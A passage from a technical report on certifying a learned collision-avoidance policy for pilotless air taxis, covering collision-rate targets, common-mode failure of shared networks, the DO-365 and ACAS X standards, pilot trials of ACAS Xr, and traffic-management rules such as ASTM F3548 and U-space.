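With the risk ratio of 0.05 from the earlier example and perfect equipment, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the 10⁻⁹ target, and better computers would not reduce it. With a risk ratio of 10⁻⁴ and equipment that is unavailable in one conflict in 1,000, the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and the equipment causes most of it. To meet the target, the applicant must divide a total of about 10⁻⁴ between q and r.

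### The collision targets in use

The 10⁻⁹ limit in SC-VTOL applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to mid-air collisions from all causes, so an applicant has to take a limit on those collisions from another source.

The clearest figures are for drones. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) includes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ mid-air collisions per flight hour where aircraft mainly keep themselves apart, which is mostly in uncontrolled airspace, and 10⁻⁹ where air traffic control separates them. The UK also uses the JARUS targets, and the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* mentions work with JARUS on updated accident data.

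SORA does not cover flights that carry people. It also leaves collisions between drones to a future revision, and operators with many simultaneous flights are expected to have their own method of keeping their aircraft apart. An air taxi company therefore can't simply adopt SORA's targets, even though EASA describes them as equivalent to the safety level of the certified category, which covers passenger flights.

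In 2008, a NATO group set a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, for all airspace and types of operation. Air Pilots' *Sense and avoid for RPAS and UAS* (2012) traces the number to ICAO, which introduced it for the loss of vertical separation in airspace where high-flying aircraft may be 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. The pilots' organisation objects that collision statistics for crewed aircraft do not support it as a general target. The objection seems fair, since a figure for airliners in cruise has no obvious connection with air taxis over a city.

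The table applies these targets to the invented fleet. The last column assumes ten times as many potential NMACs, or one per 1,000 flight hours.

| Source of target | Collisions per flight hour | Average interval for the fleet | Required risk ratio | Required risk ratio with ten times the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA, mainly uncontrolled airspace | 10⁻⁷ | 50 years | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| NATO group | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 years | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
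| SORA, mainly controlled airspace | 10⁻⁹ | 5,000 years | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

The possible targets differ by a factor of 100, so the applicant should agree on one with the authority before training the policy. A taxi that flies through both controlled and uncontrolled airspace in one flight would need to meet the stricter target, at least in the controlled part. The applicant and the authority also need to agree whether to count collisions or aircraft, because a crash between two of the operator's taxis is one collision but involves two aircraft.

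The conflict rate matters as much as the target, and published data are of limited help. The NASA analysis simulated about 20,000 uncrewed flights against each of 21 days of recorded radar traffic from 2012. An uncrewed aircraft encountered an aircraft flying under visual rules about once every 4.4 hours. *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data* defines an encounter very broadly, including aircraft up to 100 seconds from closest approach and 2,000 feet apart in height. If the taxis had the same encounter rate, the invented figure of one potential NMAC in 10,000 hours would mean that, without avoidance, about one encounter in 2,250 became an NMAC.

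However, the simulation excluded encounters between two uncrewed aircraft and everything below 500 feet. Most of a taxi fleet's encounters will probably be between its own aircraft, near the landing sites. The operator would have to estimate the rate of these encounters from its routes and timetable.

The estimate also goes out of date as the fleet grows. If the number of taxis in the same airspace doubles and their flight plans are no better coordinated, each one meets other taxis about twice as often, so the required risk ratio falls by half. A policy that is good enough for 60 taxis may be inadequate for 120, even though neither the weights nor the aircraft have changed.

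A fuller calculation would use an event tree, which starts with a conflict and branches according to whether each layer of protection works. Melnyk, Schrage and colleagues (2014) used this method to derive requirements for drones' avoidance systems from a target fatality rate. Counting deaths instead of collisions makes a large difference for small drones, since many collisions with them might kill nobody, but less of a difference for air taxis full of passengers.

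### Why copies of one network are not independent

Engineers often meet a strict probability target by installing two of something. If each of two computers has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. The general formula is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Running a second copy of a network on the same inputs does not reduce the probability of a bad choice. The copies do the same arithmetic, so if one makes a bad choice, the other makes the same one with probability 1. A majority vote among three copies will overrule a computer with a damaged memory, but it will not catch a bad choice by the network, because all three copies will make it.

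A second network trained from a different random starting point might make different mistakes. But if both networks learned in the same simulator with the same reward, both may perform poorly in situations the simulator left out. Suppose, for illustration, that each makes a bad choice with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the second is wrong in one-fifth of the cases where the first is wrong. The probability that both are wrong is then 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 20,000 times the 10⁻¹⁰ for independent networks.

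EASA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant shows that they are independent, and no single failure may have a catastrophic result, however unlikely the failure is. Applicants must therefore perform a common-mode analysis, a search for shared causes that could defeat redundancy. EASA's examples include errors in requirements and software. The analysis must cover level A items too.

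Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, raised this concern about collision avoidance in 2010, when it asked for independent systems to avoid common-mode failures in its requirements for uncrewed aircraft (quoted by Scheff). EUROCAE's *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025) is more detailed but covers rotors and motors, so an applicant would have to adapt it to an avoidance policy.

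Shared weights also remove some of the protection that normally comes from having two aircraft in an encounter. If two human pilots each miss the other aircraft one time in ten, and do so independently, both miss it one time in 100. Suppose instead that two identical taxis approach head-on at the same height and speed, and each policy receives only relative positions and speeds. Both policies receive the same inputs, so they choose the same manoeuvre. The shared policy helps if both taxis turn right, because they pass safely, but if both climb, they stay on a collision course.

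An average per flight hour can also hide errors that come in clusters. Suppose the policy takes account of only four nearby aircraft and works badly when a fifth is close. If a taxi meets this situation once in 20,000 flight hours (an invented figure), the fleet would meet it ten times a year on average. All ten might happen on one evening, when a thunderstorm closes several landing sites and the taxis crowd around the rest.

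For the Enhanced category, EASA requires provisions for in-service monitoring of equipment whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Because all 60 taxis share a policy, a bad choice on one is evidence of the same flaw in the other 59, so the operator may have to ground the whole fleet until the manufacturer fixes the flaw and the authority approves the fix.

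## Meeting the detect-and-avoid and collision-avoidance standards

Once a safety target is agreed, the applicant needs a means of compliance for the avoidance function. For ordinary equipment, this is usually a minimum operational performance standard (MOPS), which sets the required performance and tests for one type of equipment. Several MOPS now cover avoidance. Some specify only what the equipment must achieve, which leaves room for a learned policy, while others specify the algorithm itself.

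### DO-365 and the numbers for "well clear"

DO-365 is RTCA's standard for detect and avoid on uncrewed aircraft. US operating rules don't define "well clear" as a distance, but software needs numbers, so the committee supplied them. En route, two aircraft lose well clear when three conditions hold at the same time:

- They are less than 450 feet apart vertically.
- On their present courses, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
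- A measure of the remaining time, called modified tau, has fallen to 35 seconds.

The formula for the last one is:

modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × v)

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, v is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. Once r falls below D, modified tau counts as zero. Dividing r by v alone would be misleading for two aircraft that converge slowly, because it would give a long time even when they were a few hundred feet apart.

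If two air taxis approach head-on at 60 metres per second each, modified tau reaches 35 seconds when they are 4.5 kilometres apart, 38 seconds before they would meet. A volume that large would set off constant alerts around an airport, so DO-365 defines a smaller one for use there, without a time condition. Under that definition, the same two taxis would lose well clear at 457 metres, less than four seconds before contact. The equipment predicts the loss and alerts earlier, but there is much less margin for a late or wrong response.

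| Situation | Horizontal | Vertical | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| Terminal area | 1,500 feet | 450 feet | None |
| En route, traffic with no transponder or position broadcast | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | None |
| Small drone near a crewed aircraft | 2,000 feet | 250 feet | None |
| Near mid-air collision, for comparison | 500 feet | 100 feet | None |

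It is not settled which row applies to air taxis. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* reports that ACAS Xr, the avoidance system under development for eVTOLs, can treat traffic as flying in "structured" airspace, which is dense and cooperative like that expected for air taxis. It then uses the terminal-area volume. When NASA flew the system in October 2023, nobody had set criteria for applying the "structured" label. In the head-on example, the choice of row makes a tenfold difference in the distance the policy must keep.

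DO-365 also defines three alerts. A preventive alert points out traffic that is near in altitude but should stay well clear. A corrective alert means the aircraft will lose well clear unless the pilot acts, and a warning alert means the pilot must act at once. The display shades the headings and vertical speeds to avoid, and the pilot picks a manoeuvre outside the shading. Under instrument flight rules, the remote pilot agrees a corrective manoeuvre with air traffic control before flying it.

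This arrangement is awkward for a pilotless taxi. Smith, Rorie and colleagues explain in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* that the standard always assumes a manual response to well-clear alerts and allows automation only for collision-avoidance commands. A policy that automatically turns the aircraft to stay well clear doesn't fit that assumption, even if it keeps every distance in the table. The applicant would have to reach agreement with the authority on this difference, probably in an issue paper.

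The sensors have to find two kinds of traffic. Cooperative aircraft answer radio interrogations through a transponder or broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. To detect aircraft that do neither, the eVTOL needs its own sensor, such as radar. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) adopted the current edition of the detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365C with its first change, through TSO-C211a, and a companion radar standard through TSO-C212a. Manufacturers can therefore get the equipment approved now, but installation guidance will come later. In June, the FAA (2026) estimated that it would publish the advisory circular on detect and avoid in June 2028. When a committee member asked about such delays, an FAA representative answered that circulars take longer to publish, according to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

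### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

For decades, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses logic that a computer calculated from a model of how encounters develop. ACAS X has variants for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu), and helicopters and eVTOLs (Xr). The FAA stopped accepting new aircraft applications for TCAS II in March 2022, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made ACAS Xa an additional way to meet the international carriage requirement.

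The designers first model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For climbs and descents, the state consists of the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the command already on the display. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond late and for other aircraft that change their vertical speed without warning.

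The designers then assign costs. An NMAC costs a great deal, a command to the pilot costs a little, and reversing an earlier command costs something in between. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates, for every situation s and action a:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost. The second is the average future cost, weighted by the probability P of each next situation s′ and assuming the lowest-cost action a′ from then on. The computer calculates these costs before any aircraft flies, and the avoidance unit stores the results as a large table.

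In flight, the unit's sensors are imperfect, so it keeps several possible tracks for the other aircraft, each with a weight. Every second, it looks up the penalty for each command under each track and takes the weighted average. It then adds penalties for the circumstances, for example to rule out a descent near the ground, and issues the command with the lowest total.

In the following example, all numbers are invented:

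| The other aircraft will pass | No command | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet below | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| At the same height | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 200 feet above | 20 | 60 | 5 |

If the weights of the three rows are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average costs are 29 for no command, 13.5 for a climb and 41 for a descent, so the unit orders a climb. If the tracks are less certain and the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the costs are 26, 29 and 29, so the unit waits. Waiting has a low cost while there is time because the table accounts for the unit's ability to issue a command a second later.

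Reinforcement learning optimizes nearly the same quantity. The reward is the cost with its sign reversed, and training estimates the long-run total from simulated flights instead of calculating it from known probabilities. Networks are useful in practice because tables grow quickly with the number of inputs. A table with five inputs is manageable, but one with the invented taxi policy's 25 would be impossibly large. Even the ACAS Xu table takes up so much memory that researchers have trained networks to copy it.

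ACAS X is therefore a useful precedent for applicants, because authorities have accepted its avoidance logic even though engineers did not choose each manoeuvre. But that acceptance depends on features that a learned policy lacks. The designers can state the model and the penalties in full, the calculation finds the best action for that model (apart from the approximations in the table), and every manufacturer installs the same logic. The committees could so spend years examining one design, whereas each learned policy would need its own examination.

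### The drone standards, DO-386 and DO-396

RTCA publishes the ACAS Xu standard as DO-386, and EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-275. The standard is for large drones and covers both staying well clear of other aircraft and avoiding collisions. DO-365 includes it as one of its equipment classes, and it is accepted under TSO-C211a.

EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) is 1,810 pages long. Its second volume sets out the algorithms as computer code, and a test suite compares the output of a manufacturer's unit with expected results. ACAS Xu combines the most urgent well-clear alert and the collision-avoidance command into a single "resolution advisory", which gives the pilot or the aircraft a specific maneuver to fly, such as a climb or a turn to a given heading. International rules give a resolution advisory priority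 over air traffic control instructions.

A learned policy would fail the standard's test suite wherever it chose a manoeuvre other than the expected one, even if its choice was better. The standard lists a few optional changes, such as changing the height below which the unit gives no advisories, but the suite does not cover them, so a manufacturer that makes one of these changes must write its own safety case. The software must also follow DO-178C, the conventional guidance for airborne software.

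Even an unmodified ACAS Xu unit would suit an air taxi poorly. By default, it gives no advisories below 1,000 feet, where a taxi may spend much of a short flight. The 2020 edition of the standard also leaves out terminal areas. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) scheduled a revision that would add them, with publication planned for June 2026.

DO-396, the standard for ACAS sXu, applies the same approach to small drones and uses the smaller well-clear volume in the table above. It does not cover passenger aircraft, but it still matters to the taxi operator because a delivery drone that meets a taxi may be running ACAS sXu.

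### ACAS Xr is still a draft

ACAS Xr comes closest to what an air taxi needs. It has two configurations. The collision-avoidance configuration is for a pilot on board and works much like TCAS II, with a traffic advisory to draw the pilot's attention and then a resolution advisory. The detect-and-avoid configuration is for remote pilots and adds earlier well-clear alerts and shading. Both can order turns as well as climbs and descents, whereas TCAS II orders only vertical manoeuvres.

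EUROCAE announced its version, ED-354, on 23 March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) released only a draft, with comments due in early May, although Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE publishes MOPS for airborne collision avoidance systems* described it as published. RTCA had planned to publish its version in June 2026. That month, the FAA still listed it as work in progress, without a document number, so neither RTCA nor the FAA had adopted it by then. The FAA intends to adopt it through TSO-C211b.

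Political pressure to finish the standard has grown since January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a bill that would require the FAA to work with the standards body to complete and publish the standard. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports an MIT simulation of the accident in which ACAS Xr was the only system tested that consistently avoided the collision. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one encounter, and an approval has to cover many thousands of different ones.

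An applicant can follow the draft but can't yet count on it as an accepted means of compliance. Timetables in this field often slip. For example, RTCA expected to publish 27 documents in 2025 but published 18.

### Where the standards leave room for a learned policy

DO-365 most clearly leaves room for a learned policy. It sets performance requirements for staying well clear and requires that function to work alongside collision avoidance, but EUROCAE confirms that it does not prescribe an algorithm for either. A developer could submit a neural network that keeps the required distances and gives the required alerts, though the network would still have to pass the conventional software checks.

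The airliner standard, DO-385 (RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)*, 2018), also allows a manufacturer to depart from requirements that stem from the original implementation, provided it supplies evidence of equivalent performance and the alternative still meets every interoperability provision. A neural network could arguably qualify. However, the introduction to the ACAS Xu standard has no matching clause, and DO-385 covers only vertical advisories against cooperative traffic. An air taxi company could therefore more easily cite the clause to support its case than gain approval under it.

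ASTM International's F3442 standard comes closest to setting requirements only for results. It covers drones no more than 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots, in airspace where they seldom meet crewed aircraft. Against traffic that broadcasts its position, the drone's risk ratio for NMACs must be 0.18 or less, and it must lose well clear no more than 0.40 times as often as it would without the detect-and-avoid system. Against traffic that does not broadcast, the limits are 0.30 and 0.50.

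The hypothetical taxi is too fast for F3442, and the standard's risk ratios would not be strict enough anyway. The taxi was assumed to have 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour without avoidance. A risk ratio of 0.18 reduces that to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 18 times the loosest target considered earlier, 10⁻⁷. To meet that target with this ratio, the operator would have to plan flights well enough to cut potential NMACs from one per 10,000 flight hours to one per 180,000.

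RTCA's committee has also planned guidance on validating new collision-avoidance systems. It is meant to set out development steps, safety measures and the encounter models needed to show that a new system is robust and works with existing ones. An applicant with a learned policy would probably find this guidance more useful than another fixed algorithm. Publication was planned for December 2026.

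### Coordination with other aircraft

Two aircraft that are avoiding each other must choose compatible manoeuvres. If one climbs, the other must not climb into it. A policy with an excellent record against traffic that flies straight can still be dangerous against traffic that also manoeuvres.

TCAS II uses short radio messages to keep two aircraft from choosing the same manoeuvre. When an airliner's unit chooses to climb, it sends the other aircraft a message meaning "do not pass above me", and the other unit must then rule out climbing past it. If both units choose to climb at the same instant, each detects the clash, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Because each address is unique, only one aircraft reverses, even when both are air taxis running the same learned policy.

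Coordinated advisories can fail to prevent a collision if one crew doesn't follow its advisory, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS II told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed a controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. In 2008, RTCA's committee revised TCAS II to improve the way it reverses advisories.

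ICAO's requirements for airliner collision-avoidance systems suggest how much coordination helps. The logic must reduce collisions to no more than 18% of the number without the system when the other aircraft is unequipped, and to 4% when both aircraft are equipped and respond. If the other aircraft is equipped but does not respond, the limit rises to 32%, probably because the first aircraft's system has chosen a manoeuvre to complement one that the other aircraft does not make.

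DO-382, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-264, extends coordination to mixed equipment. It is meant to ensure that a new collision-avoidance function does not make existing systems perform worse, including when the new function also keeps aircraft well clear. RTCA requires any avoidance standard within its scope to show how it traces to DO-382. Two aircraft may coordinate by exchanging messages as equals, or one may listen for the other's advisory and adapt to it. The second method suits a small drone meeting an airliner.

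Designers could make a learned policy obey an incoming message by blocking the outputs that the message forbids. If a message from an airliner rules out passing above, the software removes the climbs and flies the highest-ranked manoeuvre that remains. Blocking is simple to program and check, but the network may rank the remaining manoeuvres badly if such restrictions were rare in training. If an airliner rules out passing above and a helicopter rules out passing below, the air taxi may be left with only turns and a change of speed.

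Sending messages is harder because the taxi must commit to a direction early enough for the other aircraft to use it, then keep to it unless there is a strong reason to reverse. A policy that recalculates every second may switch from a climb to a descent and back when the two options score nearly the same. A policy trained only against copies of itself may also come to rely on reactions that a TCAS II aircraft will not make.

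The applicant could avoid part of this problem by limiting the learned policy to keeping well clear and installing a standard ACAS unit to handle the last half-minute before a possible collision. The policy's manoeuvres would still have to avoid interfering with either aircraft's collision avoidance. ACAS Xr would be the suitable unit for an eVTOL, but the applicant can't yet buy it as approved equipment.

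Coordination also stops near the ground. TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, to avoid distracting crews who are landing or taking off. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, asked 12 pilots about lowering the ACAS Xa limits from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. Below the current limits, a landing airliner's equipment will not instruct its crew to manoeuvre to avoid an air taxi.

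### How pilots responded to ACAS Xr in NASA's tests

NASA has tested early versions of ACAS Xr with pilots in two simulators and in flight. These versions used the calculated table, not a neural network, but the trials are the best available evidence on how such commands work in an eVTOL.

Smith and colleagues put 12 helicopter pilots in a fixed simulator that modelled a winged eVTOL at 120 knots. Each pilot flew 30 single-intruder encounters, 10 in each of three conditions. In the first, the pilots flew the resolution advisories by hand. In the second, the aircraft flew them automatically within a second while the pilot watched. In the third, the pilots could respond to the earlier well-clear alerts.

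Automation made little difference to separation. The aircraft lost well clear in 65 of 120 encounters with manual responses and in 68 of 120 with automatic ones, and no encounter in the study ended in an NMAC. Pilots took about two seconds on average to respond manually, well under the five seconds that ACAS Xr assumes, so automation had little delay to remove. However, they were expecting a conflict each time, and the researchers consider these the fastest responses one could reasonably expect. Early action mattered far more, and pilots lost well clear in only nine of 120 encounters when they could use the well-clear alerts.

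The pilots switched off the automatic manoeuvre in eight of 120 encounters, most often because it was taking them too close to the ground, and switched off the automatic return to course in 14. After a turn, the autopilot sometimes tried to regain its route by continuing around a full circle, which could put the aircraft back on a collision course. All four severe losses of separation in the study happened because pilots turned back too early. An applicant should therefore test the return to course as well as the avoidance manoeuvre, particularly if the learned policy hands control back to a conventional autopilot.

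In the flight test, Rorie and Smith used two Sikorsky helicopters over Long Island Sound, one with ACAS Xr and the other as the intruder. The crews completed 32 of 33 planned encounters. The pilots followed every advisory. The software turned each advisory into a flight path within a second, but it once failed to stop a turn after the advisory had ended.

There were no NMACs, but this doesn't show that the system prevented any. For safety, the planned paths already kept the helicopters at least 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 feet) apart horizontally, which is outside the NMAC limit. The advisories are more informative. One crossing encounter led to a 122-degree turn in the direction the intruder was flying. In two others, the system ordered a climb, weakened it to level flight and then ordered a climb again, which made the pilots consider it unreliable. The test conductor stopped one head-on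 encounter after ACAS Xr ordered a descent and then level flight while the intruder was still descending towards the helicopter's altitude.

Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance* reports similar behaviour in a later version. In 2025, the company flew more than 130 encounters between a drone and a Cessna, using a small antenna that would be easier to fit on an eVTOL. Turn advisories often reversed between left and right near closest approach. The next version corrects some other faults.

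The company also tested whether the equipment would reject false positions. The equipment compares a broadcast position with its own radio measurement and accepts a difference in range of up to 1,115 feet, more than twice the horizontal limit for an NMAC. It usually applied the 1,115-foot limit correctly, but sometimes accepted larger errors and sometimes rejected accurate positions. A policy trained on perfect positions would encounter such errors in service.

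### What hover and slow flight change

In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance with ACAS*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues compared phases of flight in a motion simulator. Six helicopter pilots each flew 60 encounters, split equally between cruise at 110 knots, near-hover at 10 knots and an approach to a landing site. Half used the detect-and-avoid (DAA) configuration and half used the collision-avoidance (CAS) configuration.

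| | Cruise, DAA | Cruise, CAS | Hover, DAA | Hover, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters that lost well clear | 6% | 25% | 38% | 67% |
| Encounters within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically | 6% | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| Advisories not fully followed | 11% | 18% | 46% | 13% |
| Average response to a vertical advisory | 1.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

Geometry explains much of the difference. In 30 seconds, an aircraft covers about 5,600 feet at 110 knots but about 500 feet at 10 knots, so turning hardly moves a hovering taxi out of the way, and it has to climb, descend or speed up instead. Vertical-only advisories were more common in hover, occurring in 80% of encounters with the CAS configuration, compared with 48% in cruise. In hover, the intruder's speed also determines most of the closing speed, which the taxi can do little to change.

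An air taxi may also be unable to climb. The assumed climb rate for ACAS Xr was 1,000 feet per minute in the simulators and 500 in the flight test, which would gain 500 and 250 feet respectively in 30 seconds. An air taxi that has lost thrust may climb far more slowly.

Speeding up helps, but the displays did not make this obvious. During slow encounters in the flight test, NASA told the pilots to accelerate to at least 40 knots while following the advisory. The spoken command mentioned only the turn, climb or descent, and the pilots took about seven seconds to start accelerating. Both pilots asked for the word "accelerate" in the command. That delay was measured in only three encounters. The pilots were also busy flying the set-up by hand, so the delay might be shorter in normal service. An automatic policy needs to be able to choose its speed.

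Descents near the ground caused the most trouble in the simulator. With the DAA configuration, every advisory that pilots refused in hover was a descent they judged too close to the terrain. That configuration has no fixed minimum height for descents and treats the ground as another intruder, whereas the CAS configuration issues no descent advisories below 750 feet. A pilotless taxi would have no pilot to refuse an unsafe descent, so the applicant needs to show that the policy, or a separate limit on its outputs, accounts for the ground and buildings.

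Pilots in the same trials also found hover and approach the most difficult phases for ACAS Xr alerts, according to Smith and Rorie in *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr*. They attributed part of the difficulty to the simulated aircraft and to habits from flying helicopters.

All four NMACs in these NASA trials, out of 120 encounters, happened on approach. The CAS configuration gives no resolution advisories there, and pilots took an average of 23 seconds to manoeuvre after the traffic advisory. The DAA configuration gives only vertical resolution advisories there, and pilots followed them in under three seconds on average, yet each configuration had two NMACs. These simulations used perfect position data and one intruder at a time, whereas an air taxi near a busy landing site would have imperfect data and more than one intruder at a time.

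## Meeting the rules for traffic management services

The avoidance standards cover the last minute or two before a possible collision. How often an air taxi comes that close depends largely on strategic deconfliction before take-off. For uncrewed aircraft, digital services handle this deconfliction. They are called UAS traffic management (UTM) in the United States and U-space in Europe. Regulators designed both for drones without passengers, so an air taxi company can't simply sign up for them.

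### Two overlapping flights under ASTM F3548

An operator describes each flight as a chain of volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and end time. Two flights conflict if their volumes overlap in both space and time, and one operator then has to replan.

Different operators may use different service providers, so the providers need a common way to exchange plans. ASTM International's *ASTM F3548-21* (2021) defines one. The main provider role in the standard is strategic coordination, which means detecting overlaps between plans and checking how well flights keep to their plans overall. Other roles cover alerts about aircraft that stray from their plans and the handling of restricted airspace.

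A shared index lists which providers have flights in each area, and the providers send each other the details directly. No central computer approves the flights. Before registering a new flight, a provider must prove that it holds the latest version of every nearby flight plan. This stops two operators from claiming the same volume of airspace at the same moment.

Suppose an authority extended the standard to air taxis. Taxi A flies east and aircraft B, from another company, flies north at the same height. Both fly at 60 metres per second, and each operator reserves the crossing point for 30 seconds before and after its aircraft's planned crossing time. The times are invented.

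| | Taxi A at the crossing | Aircraft B at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| First plans | 10:04:30 to 10:05:30 | 10:05:00 to 10:06:00 |
| After B replans | 10:04:30 to 10:05:30 | 10:05:45 to 10:06:45 |
| What happens | A arrives at 10:06:00 | B is due at 10:06:15 |

A's operator files first, and its provider accepts the plan. B's provider then finds a 30-second overlap. The flights have equal priority, so B's operator has to change its plan, and it delays departure by 45 seconds. If B were on a police or medical mission, European rules would give it priority, and A's provider would change or withdraw A's authorisation. ASTM International's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the topics for the next edition. Fairness matters because a large fleet could file early and take the best slots.

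Both operators activate their plans shortly before take-off. At 10:03:00, A's learned policy slows the taxi to half speed for two minutes to let a helicopter pass. By 10:04:00 the taxi is 30 seconds late, and from then on it is outside its volume. Under F3548 the flight becomes "nonconforming", and A's provider can alert the others. If the taxi could not return to its plan, the flight would become "contingent", and the provider would publish new volumes covering where it was likely to go.

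How soon B's operator gets the alert depends on the local rules. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2022) counts an aircraft as nonconforming once it is outside its volume more than 5% of the time. The provider should then alert the operator within five seconds in 99% of cases. If a provider applied the 5% threshold to a single 12-minute flight, a taxi could spend 36 seconds outside its volume before it counted as nonconforming. B's operator would then get the alert about A at around 10:04:41, 79 seconds before A reaches the crossing.

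If B does not react, the aircraft pass about 640 metres (2,100 feet) apart. That is too close under the en route definition of well clear (4,000 feet) but acceptable under the terminal-area one (1,500 feet). By avoiding the helicopter, the policy has created a second encounter that was in neither plan.

A's operator could ask for a new authorisation in flight. EASA allows a provider to update an authorisation to accommodate an avoiding manoeuvre, such as a hover, as long as the update creates no new conflict. In this case, A's new slot at the crossing would overlap B's, so the provider would have to refuse. A's original authorisation would remain valid even though the taxi could no longer keep to it.

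### Certifying a U-space provider

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) lets member states designate U-space airspace, where drones may fly only with the support of certain services. Four are mandatory:

- Network identification shares each drone's identity and position.
- Geo-awareness supplies airspace restrictions.
- Flight authorisation checks plans for overlaps.
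- Traffic information reports nearby aircraft.

Member states can also require weather information and conformance monitoring, which detects aircraft outside their volumes. Without conformance monitoring, B's operator might learn only from the traffic information that A was late.

A provider needs a certificate from the national authority where it has its main place of business, or from EASA if it is based outside the EU. It must show that it can deliver the service safely and continuously, that it has enough capital and liability cover, and that it has a plan for outages. An operator that provides these services for itself counts as a provider too. Warwick reports in *ANRA First Approved As EU-Wide U-Space Service Provider* that the evaluation of ANRA Technologies UK took almost two years.

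The certificate would not help a passenger fleet much at present. According to EASA, U-space "is not foreseen to support passenger operations", because it was designed on the assumption that a collision between two drones has limited consequences. To include pilotless passenger aircraft, the whole framework would have to be reassessed with a stricter safety level, and perhaps more services and onboard equipment would become mandatory. An applicant planning to use U-space authorisation in the safety case would therefore need an agreement with the authorities that does not yet exist.

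### The US proposal and the plans for air taxis

The United States has no certificate for UTM providers yet. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes an interim process that "is not a certification process". The agency evaluates how much a service reduces risk, and drone operators who use the service can claim safety credit when they apply for waivers or exemptions. These operators still need their own way to avoid crewed aircraft.

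The first approvals went to the delivery companies Zipline and Wing in July 2024, according to the US government's ICAO paper *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025). DroneUp and ANRA followed in October. These approvals cover conflicts between drones at or below 400 feet. In September 2025, the US government still listed prioritisation and conformance monitoring for situational awareness as capabilities to be added. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on an earlier trial, also calls for more work on aggregate conformance monitoring and on "availability arbitration", the procedure for deciding whether a provider has stopped working.

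The proposed Part 146 would create a certificate for "automated data service providers", the companies that supply these services. Smith, in *FAA Part 146*, considers it one of the biggest changes yet in the FAA's plans for integrating drones. Part 146 is in the same rulemaking as Part 108, so it too was still under White House review on 3 December 2026. Ryan also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

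The FAA has no equivalent approval process for air taxis, only a 2023 concept of operations. The concept begins with piloted taxis on existing routes under existing rules. As traffic grows, taxis would move into corridors, where operators would share their plans through third-party services and controllers would not routinely separate the aircraft. The FAA has not yet written the rules for these corridors, so nobody can certify a learned policy against them.

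The direction of policy is favourable, though. The *AAM National Strategy* (2026) recommends planning for automation that can work with AI-based third-party services. FAA officials described UTM as a proof of concept for wider airspace modernisation, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Leaders Tell XPONENTIAL 2026* (2026). On its UTM page, the FAA says only that lessons from the drone trials may apply to passenger flights.

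### Assurance levels for ground software

RTCA's DO-278A is the usual standard for software in ground-based air traffic systems. It is the counterpart of DO-178C, which covers airborne software, and has six assurance levels, from AL1 (strictest) to AL6. AL1, AL2 and AL3 correspond to DO-178C's levels A, B and C, while AL5 and AL6 correspond to D and E. AL4 falls between C and D and has no equivalent.

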